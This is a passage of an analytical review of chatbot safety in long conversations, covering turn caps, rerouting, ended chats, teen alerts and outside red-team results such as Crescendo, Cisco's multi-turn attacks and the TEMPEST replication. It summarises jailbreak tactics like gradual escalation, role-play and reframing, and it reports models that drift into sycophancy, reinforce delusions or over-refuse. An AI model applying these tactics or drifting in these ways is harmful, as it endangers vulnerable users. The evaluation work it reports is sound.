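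A judge's mistakes can distort training. Suppose a group has five conversations, four safe and one unsafe. A correct judge scores the safe ones 1 and the unsafe one 0, which gives the unsafe conversation an advantage of -0.8 and each of the others 0.2. If the judge misses the unsafe one, all five score 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. If the judge wrongly fails a safe one, the update discourages every good reply in it. Ma and colleagues compared six judges on 3,738 conversations and found only moderate agreement. Their rule needs no judge, but only because the researchers built each conversation and know its purpose. Real chats have no such labels, and a user's purpose can be mixed or change halfway through.

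Hu and colleagues' tutor has a different weakness, since the same model writes the attacks and scores the replies. If the model doesn't recognize a type of harm, it probably won't write attacks that elicit it or mark down replies that contain it.

Hu and colleagues' reinforcement learning stage started with 2,000 dialogues averaging 7.28 turns, and the model attempted each dialogue five times. The tutor had to score every reply, about 73,000 in all. MTSA, Guo and colleagues' method, limits computation by reusing the beginning of a conversation. They estimate that it uses 2,158 tokens for training and generation, against 1,792 for training on the last turn, an increase of about 20%. (They report 17%, which is the increase as a share of the new total.) Neither method trains on 50-turn conversations, where each attempt would take several times as much computation.

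### What the laboratories have disclosed

Published details come mainly from university researchers working with small open models, although several of Ma's co-authors work at Microsoft Research. Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning to teach Claude how to respond to people who mention suicide or self-harm. The rewards are based on human feedback and on data reflecting the company's view of Claude's ideal character. Anthropic also tests these responses over several turns, but in describing the training it doesn't specify whether a reward covers one reply or a whole conversation.

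OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This fits the concern that instructions lose influence as the text around them grows. It also suggests that some failures late in a run happen because the model loses track of a limit, not because it becomes more willing to break it. If so, rewarding refusals would be the wrong remedy for those failures.

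OpenAI gave no figures for the improvement and didn't say how it rewarded memory. The finding also concerns models that work on long tasks, which have to remember standing instructions. In a chat with a distressed user, a model may instead need to remember a remark from forty messages earlier that nobody marked as important.

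## Turn caps, break reminders, rerouting and ended chats

Besides training a model to reply differently, a company can change the product around it by limiting how long a chat lasts, sending the chat to a different model, ending it or bringing in another person. Companies can introduce these measures quickly, but most have published little evidence about whether they work.

### Limits on length

In February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chats to five turns each and 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic, and clicking a broom icon cleared the history. Microsoft defended the five-turn cap by saying that the vast majority of testers found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But 50 messages is about 25 turns if both sides' messages count, so the 1% figure doesn't show how many people the cap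 interrupted.

Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a social media backlash against the cap and a first increase, to six turns per session and 60 a day. Microsoft then added a turn counter because users found it hard to tell when a reset was coming. By June the limits were 30 turns per conversation and 300 a day, according to Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023). Microsoft was improving the model at the same time and didn't report how often strange replies occurred at each limit, so we can't tell from Bing's history how short a cap has to be.

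Later research suggests that caps do little against deliberate escalation. The automated Crescendo attacks used at most ten rounds, so a 30-turn limit allows three full attempts in one chat. Even a five-turn cap would allow much of the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, which was steepest in the first few replies.

Caps make more sense against drift. Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 handled distressed users worse when the conversation history was longer, and a reset removes that history, including any bad replies the model might build on. The reset also removes warning signs, such as an early mention of suicide, unless the service keeps something like OpenAI's safety summaries.

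Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters, limited time instead of turns. In October 2025, after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit these users to two hours of chat a day and gradually lower that limit, according to Fortune (2025). A daily limit is harder to avoid than a session cap because opening a new chat doesn't reset it.

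Both the limit and the ban depend on knowing who is under 18. Character.AI announced a new system for checking ages. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the system would work. A Welsh government guide on Hwb, apparently written before the ban took effect, warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily lie. *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was bankrupt by October 2026, so outsiders may never learn how many teenagers got around the ban or moved to a less careful service.

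ChatGPT's break reminders are much milder. Since August 2025, a pop-up during long sessions has asked whether this is a good time for a break. The version shown in OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", neither labeled as ending the chat. OpenAI presents the reminders as a way to keep users in control of their time, but it did not say how long a session must be to trigger one or how many people stop.

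### Length as a stand-in for risk

All these limits share the weakness that most long chats are harmless. Suppose a service has a million chats, of which 10,000 run past 25 turns and 500 are dangerous, and that half of the dangerous chats run past 25 turns. A cap at 25 turns would interrupt 250 dangerous chats and 9,750 harmless ones, and it would miss the other 250 dangerous chats. Although a long chat in this example is 50 times as likely to be dangerous as the average chat, 97.5% of the chats the cap interrupts are harmless.

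The harmless chats include a lot of demanding work. Okemwa notes that Bing's higher limit mattered most to technical users and people producing long texts. A programmer who loses the history after 30 turns has to explain the whole problem again, even though coding chats caused little drift in Lu and colleagues' tests. In those tests and in Cheng and colleagues' tests with virtual patients, the subject of the chat and the user's behavior were better signs of danger than the chat's length.

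Conversation length is a crude trigger, but it is acceptable for break reminders because the user can dismiss an unnecessary one with a click. A hard cap is difficult to justify on length alone, since the user loses the whole conversation. A company could use length only to decide when to run a more careful check of the transcript.

### A different model or a fresh instruction

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The automatic router that already chose between models would make the switch, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better.

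By October OpenAI had changed the plan. According to its *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a model without reasoning, the router now sent these parts of the conversation to GPT-5 Instant, which OpenAI said would provide helpful responses more quickly. Moore and colleagues later found that letting GPT-5.4 reason for longer made no reliable difference in replayed chats. This is consistent with OpenAI's decision but doesn't test it, since they used a different model. OpenAI doesn't mention telling the user about the switch in either document.

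Rerouting should help, because models differed so much in Moore and colleagues' replays. But the new model inherits the old model's replies, and in Anthropic's tests newer Claude models usually didn't change course in conversations they had inherited. A switch at turn 3 should therefore work better than one at turn 60, but the router may not recognize the problem until late. It may also detect distress but miss delusions, since some models in Aquilina and colleagues' results detected distress easily but were poor at recognizing delusions.

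Mistakenly switching a user to another model does little harm to most people, but it overrides their choice of model. A novelist who picked a model for its prose may be moved to a different one for writing a dark scene.

The company can also keep the same model and repeat its instructions during the chat. Instructions given at the start can lose influence as the history grows, so the company can insert a reminder next to the latest message. Claude users have reported such reminders in long chats, and some have complained about them.

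Kuo and colleagues' warnings, which were also placed next to the latest message, made GPT-4.1 harder to attack but lowered its score on a general knowledge test. Those warnings depended on the conversation's content, whereas a reminder based only on length appears in every long chat. If that reminder tells the model to watch for signs of delusion, the model might question the mental health of someone who is writing a long fantasy novel.

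### Chats that the model ends

In August 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat products, mainly to protect the model rather than the user. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), the company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but wants easy ways to reduce the risk in case it does. In tests before release, Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to avoid harmful tasks, showed a pattern of "apparent distress" when users sought harmful content, and tended to end such conversations in simulations when it could.

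Anthropic directs Claude to end a chat only when the user asks it to, or as a last resort after several attempts to redirect the user have failed and there is no hope of a productive conversation. It also directs Claude not to end a chat if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else. After Claude ends a chat, the user can't send new messages in it, but can start another immediately or edit an earlier message in the ended chat and continue from there.

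These rules suit their stated purpose, because a new chat or an edited branch leaves the abuse behind and the model no longer has to process it. As a defense against misuse, they have two large gaps. First, Claude is meant to end a chat after a series of failed redirections, but gradual escalation works by giving the model little to refuse. Second, persistent users who do get refused can go back and edit their messages, as testers usually did in Russinovich and colleagues' Crescendo experiments.

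On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs that the user is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the new safeguards would start rolling out within weeks.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even where that detail is available elsewhere, and won't reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. It said these limits apply whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even if a question looks harmless and the account shows no violent intent. Because these rules are fixed, users can't get around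 them by giving false context, but ChatGPT will also refuse some historians and students.

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly opposite rules for a user who may hurt somebody. Anthropic tells Claude to stay in the conversation if the risk is imminent, while OpenAI lets ChatGPT leave if the user seems fixated. The rules can be compatible because a fixated user is not always an imminent threat, but some users will be both.

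One argument for ending a chat is that the model may feed a user's fixation by discussing it, as in the loop that appears in chats with delusional users. Another is that each further reply could give an attacker something useful. But ending the chat leaves the user with the same thoughts and one fewer place to express them, and they can open another chatbot that knows nothing of the earlier conversation. It also removes the chance to calm the user down or learn more about what they intend.

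The argument against ending a chat is stronger when the user is suicidal, because someone who has confided only in the chatbot would face a harsher version of the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues consider a hazard. Anthropic's exception covers such a user, and OpenAI's new trigger, as Constantin describes it, concerns harm to other people. But a user may want to hurt others and then die, and neither company has published how its system handles that case.

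False alarms matter more when a system ends chats than when it shows reminders. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if it wrongly ended one chat a week per million users, more than 1,000 chats would be lost each week. Requiring several ended chats before a pause protects users only if the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because a crime writer who returns to the same manuscript can be misread again for the same reason.

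OpenAI has not published an error rate or the number of ended chats that leads to a pause. It promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027 and said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Marteklas (2026), in *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (roughly, "Is OpenAI looking after safety or just washing its hands?"), agrees that the changes are needed but calls them overdue and suspects that the company mainly wants legal protection. The missing numbers matter more than the motive because they would show whether the rule works.

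### Bringing in another person

If a model shouldn't abandon someone in crisis and can't be relied on to help them, the remaining option is to involve a person. The simplest way is to show the user the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, but the user still has to make the call.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026, tries to close that gap for adults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), it works like this:

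1. The user names one adult in the settings, who must accept the invitation within a week.
2. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways to start that conversation themselves.
3. A small team of trained people reviews the situation, with the aim of finishing in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up in a potentially concerning way. It contains no part of the chat.

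Human review should catch many false alarms before they reach anyone. The warning in step 2 respects the user's privacy, but it could also lead them to deny what they wrote or switch to another chatbot. They can also remove the contact at any time. The feature covers only people who set it up beforehand, and someone who is isolated, or whose distress comes from the people closest to them, may have nobody to name. OpenAI has published no figures on how many people have enrolled or how often a contact has helped.

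Teenagers have a similar system, in which a parent links an account to the teenager's and receives alerts. Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky of Common Sense Media, a US group that campaigns on children's use of technology, raised doubts about it in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* in August 2026. They warned that most families never adopt parental controls, and that alerts that often fail may give parents a false sense of safety.

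### The test of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media published its own test two months later. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026, is a set of protections that switch on when an account seems to belong to someone aged 13 to 17. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

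To test the alerts, the institute created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent account. Testers then played four teenagers in crisis, in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Every conversation contained explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, but no parent account received an alert.

Longer tests did trigger alerts. Before the launch, one account sent 990 prompts over several weeks, 541 of which psychiatrists had judged beforehand to call for crisis resources. Its parent account received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, another account sent 450 prompts and also triggered two alerts, both within an hour of the relevant tests.

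The institute concludes that alerts depend on an account's accumulated history, not on how serious a message is. OpenAI instead says that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It also says that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

Both explanations fit the main pattern, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. The institute found that some of its new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, which counts against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute didn't say how many. Researchers could settle this by linking accounts, using them only for homework for two weeks, and then making a single explicit disclosure. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who sets up alerts in response to a crisis has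 no working alert for the first hours.

The institute also compared the replies to 201 prompts that its psychiatrists thought deserved a crisis response.

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A hotline, a named kind of professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

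For suicide and self-harm alone, the hotline rate fell from 88% to 77%. Before the launch, nearly all the replies contained a question, often a check on whether the teenager was safe at that moment, but afterwards only 13% did. This resembles the withdrawal that Judd and colleagues saw in OLMo-2-32b, though here it appeared between two versions of a product rather than during a chat. The reviewers still considered much of the content clinically sound, and better than before in some areas.

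The launch of the teen settings may not have caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between July and September. The institute also didn't measure how well its raters agreed. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim, based on its own larger data, that under-18 users saw more hotline information in that period. OpenAI's claim and the institute's can both be true, because a count across all teenagers rises if ChatGPT shows hotlines in more situations, including unnecessary ones. For example, the institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which needed one.

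The break reminders rarely appeared. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. In three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, they saw none. The reminders apparently depend on the length of one chat, so a teenager who spends the whole evening in the app but opens a new chat for each subject would not see them. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, ChatGPT instead asked the user to rate it in the App Store.

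Parents can also set Quiet Hours, when the app shuts down completely. This was the firmest limit in the test, and testers got around it only by changing the device's time zone.

Another test checked whether ChatGPT would detect teenagers who register as adults. Over seven days, testers used accounts with a stated age of 19 to send about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age but never switched on the teen protections. OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to decide and adds some protections in the meantime. The test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult product after giving their real age, but it was too short to show that age prediction fails.

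ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates. That makes a harsh verdict on OpenAI somewhat more credible, but the test's published methods and fixed set of prompts are better reasons to take it seriously.

### Legal duties

Companies can change voluntary measures whenever they want, as Microsoft did with Bing's turn cap. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) uses the claims against Character.AI to argue that chatbot companies should have a legal duty of care instead of relying on voluntary commitments.

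New York and California already have reminder rules for companion chatbots, and other states are following. State legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, fears a patchwork of state laws that is hard to comply with and doesn't protect children. Ambrose opposes age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans, describing them as copied from ineffective social media laws, and prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

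The October test supports part of each position. OpenAI had promised alerts and break reminders, and outsiders had to discover how rarely testers saw them, which supports an enforceable duty. But a law that only required a break reminder might have changed little, since ChatGPT already had one. A useful rule would have to specify whether time is counted across separate chats and require companies to report how often the reminder appears and what users do next.

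The objection about cutting people off applies most broadly to bans. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares keeping teenagers away from AI until adulthood to keeping an earlier generation off the internet, and says that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in that argument. The argument also largely doesn't apply to Character.AI's ban, which ended only open-ended chats with characters, the kind most likely to become intimate, and left teenagers other ways to use the service.

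Marteklas reports that, according to OpenAI, the average teenager spends less than 15 minutes a day in ChatGPT. If so, most would never reach a two-hour limit, or perhaps even a break reminder. But a small group could still talk to it for hours every night, and rules about length matter mainly for them. OpenAI could publish how many teenagers pass one, two and three hours a day, which would be far more useful to legislators than the average.

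## How vulnerability has changed across model generations

Caps, alerts and crisis contacts would matter less if newer models stayed safe in long chats without them. Developers have reported large gains on some of their own tests. Outside tests show big differences between companies' models, but successive versions from one company often perform about the same.

A fair comparison would test the old and new models on the same conversations, with the same attacker and judge. Few published figures meet that standard, because developers revise their tests as models improve and outsiders test whichever models are available at the time.

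### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Around the launch of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic compared its new models with Opus 4.1, the previous flagship, on messages and conversations about suicide and self-harm. It tested the models without its system prompt to see how they behave on their own. The table gives the share of appropriate responses.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Replayed real conversations |
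|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the failure rate fell from 2.8% to 1.4% on single messages, from 44% to 14% in multi-turn conversations, and from 64% to 9% in replays. The single-message test showed little of this improvement because failures on it were already rare.

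The multi-turn test also has a stricter standard for answers. It checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so a model can fail without giving out anything dangerous.

The replay figures may make the newer models look slightly better than they are. The replayed chats came from older Claude models, some of which had handled them badly. If Opus 4.1 or a closely related model wrote some of those replies, Opus 4.1 had to depart from its own usual behavior to pass, while Opus 4.5 was continuing a conversation started by a rather different model.

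Opus 4.5 did much worse on the replays of possibly sycophantic chats, changing course only 10% of the time, compared with 37% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had found that Haiku 4.5's pushback could feel excessive to users and reduced it in Opus 4.5, so the low score partly reflects a deliberate choice. Many of those chats may also have needed no correction, so the 10% and the 91% don't measure the same skill.

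### Lower scores in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, has newer results on suicide and self-harm. The company's policy experts write a persona, aims and tactics for a simulated user, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

| Model | Single messages, no system prompt | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, on claude.ai |
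|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67% | 54% (±14) | Not available there |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.28% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Claude's results fell from 86% for Opus 4.5 to 60% for Fable 5.1, but a harder test could explain the whole drop, because Anthropic routinely updates these tests and no model appears in both sets of results. Some of the drop may still be real, since Anthropic reported "some regressions" in June 2026 in how Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. Running Opus 4.5 through the September test would show how much of the drop comes from the models.

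The differences among the 2026 models are mostly too small to interpret. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, scored 58% and 54%. Fable 5.1 scored six points higher than Mythos 5, which is well within the margins of error. A margin of 14 points around a score of 60% corresponds to about 47 independent conversations, a small sample for tracking progress between releases.

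Length alone probably doesn't explain the gap between the first two columns. If each reply were as reliable as Fable 5.1's single-message score of 99.3%, the chance of at least one failure would reach 40% only after about 73 replies. The stricter grading and the simulated user's tactics must explain some of the difference, and erosion may explain the rest.

Fable 5.1's score rose from 60% to 94% when Anthropic tested it with the claude.ai system prompt (last column), a larger change than any between the 2026 models. A company that builds its own chatbot on Claude without similar instructions therefore gets the weaker behavior. The effect depends on the subject. The prompt raised Fable 5.1's multi-turn score on child safety from 84% to 100% but left its score on election integrity about the same (90% without it and 88% with it).

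Anthropic's reviewers also read the transcripts and found that Fable 5.1 was more likely than Mythos 5 to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, which clinicians recommend, but that it sometimes implied self-harm helps people cope. On other subjects, they found that it sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, sometimes relaxed limits it had already set, and accepted academic or historical framings somewhat more readily than Mythos 5. These weaknesses were not pervasive, but gradual escalation and reframing exploit them.

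In one transcript, a simulated user repeatedly reframed a request for a list of political supporters with made-up identities. The model declined each time, but while explaining why, it described how someone could put such a list together.

These results are one release behind, because Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### OpenAI's long-conversation figure

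OpenAI's estimate of over 95% reliability in difficult long conversations, published on October 27, 2025, covers only whether models withhold instructions for suicide or self-harm.

The model behind that figure was an October 3 update of GPT-5, which OpenAI compared with the version of August 15. The update raised scores on three other sets of difficult conversations:

| Subject | GPT-5, August 15, 2025 | GPT-5, October 3, 2025 |
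|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 50% | 97% |

These changes took seven weeks, and the model was called "GPT-5" throughout. Because the name covers versions with different levels of safety, reports of outside tests need to specify which version was tested.

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behavior, trained the model with them, and then scored it against the same guides. The scores show that the model learned what OpenAI intended, but they are weaker evidence that it became safer in ways the guides don't describe. For severe symptoms, the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses than from GPT-4o. The baselines differ, so this figure can't be compared directly with the rise from 27% to 92%, but it suggests a more modest improvement.

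In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real use and from human red-teamers, while refusing fewer harmless ones. It said the gains extend to severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request. This is the most relevant kind of improvement because single-message training handles those cases badly. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The caution also applies to safety in long chats.

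Outside tests of drift don't show steady progress. In Moore and colleagues' replays of delusional chats, newer models were sometimes worse than older ones. *Findings from an independent multi-turn capture-risk evaluation* (2026) describes fourteen short scenarios run on eight models from three companies, including Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one scenario, all eight reinforced a user's compulsive checking, and seven accepted the role of a user's only support in a crisis. Fourteen scenarios are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a weakness that appears in models from three companies probably doesn't come from one company's training alone.

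### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

The broadest outside comparison of closed models dates from May 2026. Cisco researchers Conley and Chang sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They also ran about 466 multi-turn attacks on each model, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. They tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. The table gives attack success rates for seven of the 15.

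| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |

Multi-turn rates for the 15 models ranged from 7.89% for Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for Grok. Cisco calls multi-turn vulnerability a structural property of today's leading models, but it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells protection that sits outside the model. The elevenfold range suggests that developers' choices matter a great deal, although no model reached zero.

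Conley and Chang present the two kinds of test as a pair, but they don't say whether both used the same harmful goals. The rise from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4 may therefore not be due to conversation itself, because the multi-turn attacks may have asked for things the model is more willing to provide.

The results for Amazon's models suggest that the goals or tactics did differ. An attacker with several turns can begin with a message that works alone, so with the same goals and prompts, extra turns shouldn't make success much rarer. Yet the success rate against Nova Lite fell from 63.61% with single prompts to 28.87% with multi-turn attacks. Jordan found that conversation history can make a model stricter, but a drop of almost 35 points more likely means that the single prompts contained tricks that the multi-turn attacks didn't use. Conley and Chang chose the single prompts partly because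 those prompts had worked well before.

The multi-turn rates also cover several tactics, so a model's overall rate is only a rough guide to how well it resists escalation. Across all 15 models, gradual escalation was the least successful of five strategies, at 20.04%, and role-play was the most successful, at 29.89%.

### Successive versions in Cisco's results

The study took one snapshot, but it included several pairs of older and newer models from the same company. All of them faced the same test, which is what a comparison between generations needs. The question is whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. The 95% margin for the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ is approximately

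$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of independent attempts. Each model faced about 466 attacks, but these came from only about 97 conversations, with almost five attacks in each. Attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. The true margin should lie between the one for 466 independent attempts and the one for 97.

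| Older and newer model | Multi-turn success | Change | Margin, 466 attempts | Margin, 97 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 | 23.50% → 24.68% | +1.2 | ±5.5 | ±12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 12.97% → 13.36% | +0.4 | ±4.3 | ±9.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | 11.16% → 16.20% | +5.0 | ±4.4 | ±9.6 |
| Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | 28.87% → 7.89% | -21.0 | ±4.8 | ±10.5 |

Only Amazon's newer model was clearly more resistant than its predecessor. Opus 4.6 may have been slightly weaker than Opus 4.5, but the gap exceeds the margin of error only if the attacks within a conversation were nearly independent. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear change, though the results can't rule out an improvement of several points.

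The success rate of single-prompt attacks fell from 4.74% to 2.74% with GPT-5.4. With 2,006 prompts per model, that drop is larger than the margin of error of about 1.2 points. A buyer who looked only at single prompts would have concluded that OpenAI had cut the risk by about 42% and missed that the multi-turn rate did not change.

Attacks succeeded 12.18% of the time against GPT-5.4 Mini and 12.61% against GPT-5.4 Nano, about half the rate for the full GPT-5.4. Smaller models might be less able to follow a complicated attack or to produce an answer that counts as a success. If so, a more capable successor could do worse on this test even if its developer trained it more carefully.

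### The TEMPEST replication

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, December 2025) tested whether a published attack method still worked on newer models. TEMPEST has one language model run several conversations with the target at once, abandon the unpromising ones and change tactics when the target resists. The original study reported success rates of 97% against GPT-4, 100% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 97% against Llama 3.1 70B.

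Young tested ten models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, using up to six parallel conversations of up to five turns for each request. Six models complied with 96% to 100% of the requests: Google's Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Large 3, GLM-4.6, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Cogito 2.1. The rates were lower for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B (78%) and GPT-OSS 120B (73%), MiniMax M2 (55%) and Kimi K2 Thinking (42%).

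Young concludes that eight months of safety work had not fixed the weakness. The results support this conclusion for the industry broadly, since many new models were as easy to attack as the old ones. They aren't evidence about particular companies' progress, because the study didn't test a direct successor to any of the three original models. It also used DeepSeek V3.1 as the attacker, while the original study used GPT-4, and none of the ten models it tested was a flagship commercial model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

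Much of the failure had little to do with long conversations, because several models showed hardly any resistance from the start. Mistral Large 3 gave in to the opening message every time, and attackers needed fewer than two messages per request on average against Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. The average for MiniMax M2 was 22.7, but each conversation stopped after five turns, so this can't be the length of one conversation. It matches the number of stored attacker messages per request and is better read as a measure of attacker effort.

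The attack on Mistral Large 3 took 893 model calls for 100 requests, while the attack on GPT-OSS 20B took 24,456, about 27 times as many. A newer model can therefore take many more calls to attack even if a patient attacker still succeeds most of the time, and a success rate reported without the number of calls doesn't show this.

The success rates are probably somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 was the attacker, the main judge and one of the ten targets. In a sample of 500 conversations, its labels matched Llama Guard 3's 78.8% of the time. DeepSeek V3.1 alone labeled 74 replies harmful and Llama Guard 3 alone labeled 32, a net difference of about eight percentage points. A judge that counts too many successes weakens a claim that attacks nearly always succeed, although Young argues that this tendency strengthens the findings.

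Young also found no relationship between a model's size and its resistance (rank correlation of -0.12). A sample of ten models could reveal only a strong relationship, but the result agrees with the comparison between GPT-5.4 and its smaller versions.

### The effect of reasoning

Both outside studies test a model with and without a reasoning step before its reply. In both, the difference in vulnerability is larger than almost any difference between successive model versions.

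| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, single prompts (Conley and Chang, May 2026) | 34.15% | 23.98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn attacks (Conley and Chang, May 2026) | 88.30% | 43.47% |
| Kimi K2, multi-turn attacks (Young, December 2025) | 97% | 42% |

Reasoning cut the attack success rate on Grok by 30% for single prompts and by 51% over several turns. A model that works through the conversation before answering may detect where the requests are heading, which may not be clear from a single message. This fits the training results of Miah and colleagues, whose model became harder to attack once it wrote an assessment of the user before each reply.

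The Grok comparison is cleaner because Conley and Chang describe it as the same model with one setting changed. Young also treats Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking as one model with a setting changed, but Moonshot released them as separate models. The extra training that taught Kimi K2 Thinking to reason may also have changed its refusals, so reasoning itself may account for less than the full 55 points.

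Other evidence that Young reviews is mixed. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was slightly harder to attack than its non-reasoning counterpart (34.94% against 39.14%). But another study found that reasoning models were consistently safer with reasoning switched off. Attacks that target the visible reasoning also cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. Young argues that reasoning helps against general attacks but creates a new weakness to specialized ones. That would account for the conflict, but two pairs of models are too few to confirm it.

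There is less reason to expect the same benefit from reasoning in conversations with distressed users. Moore and colleagues found no reliable gain from longer reasoning in GPT-5.4, and Fable 5.1, which always reasons before it answers, still failed 40% of Anthropic's suicide and self-harm conversations without the system prompt. A model can detect an attacker's plan by thinking about it, but in drift the model has often accepted the user's premises and reasons from them.

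Reasoning settings also complicate comparisons between generations. In August 2026 OpenAI said it runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it offers, because most usage happens there. This is sensible for estimating what most users experience, but it may understate how well the models resist attack at higher settings. Anthropic combines results with reasoning on and off when users can choose, and reports only results with reasoning on when they can't. A change in score between two Claude models can therefore come from a change in the available settings, even if the training behind their refusals is equally good.
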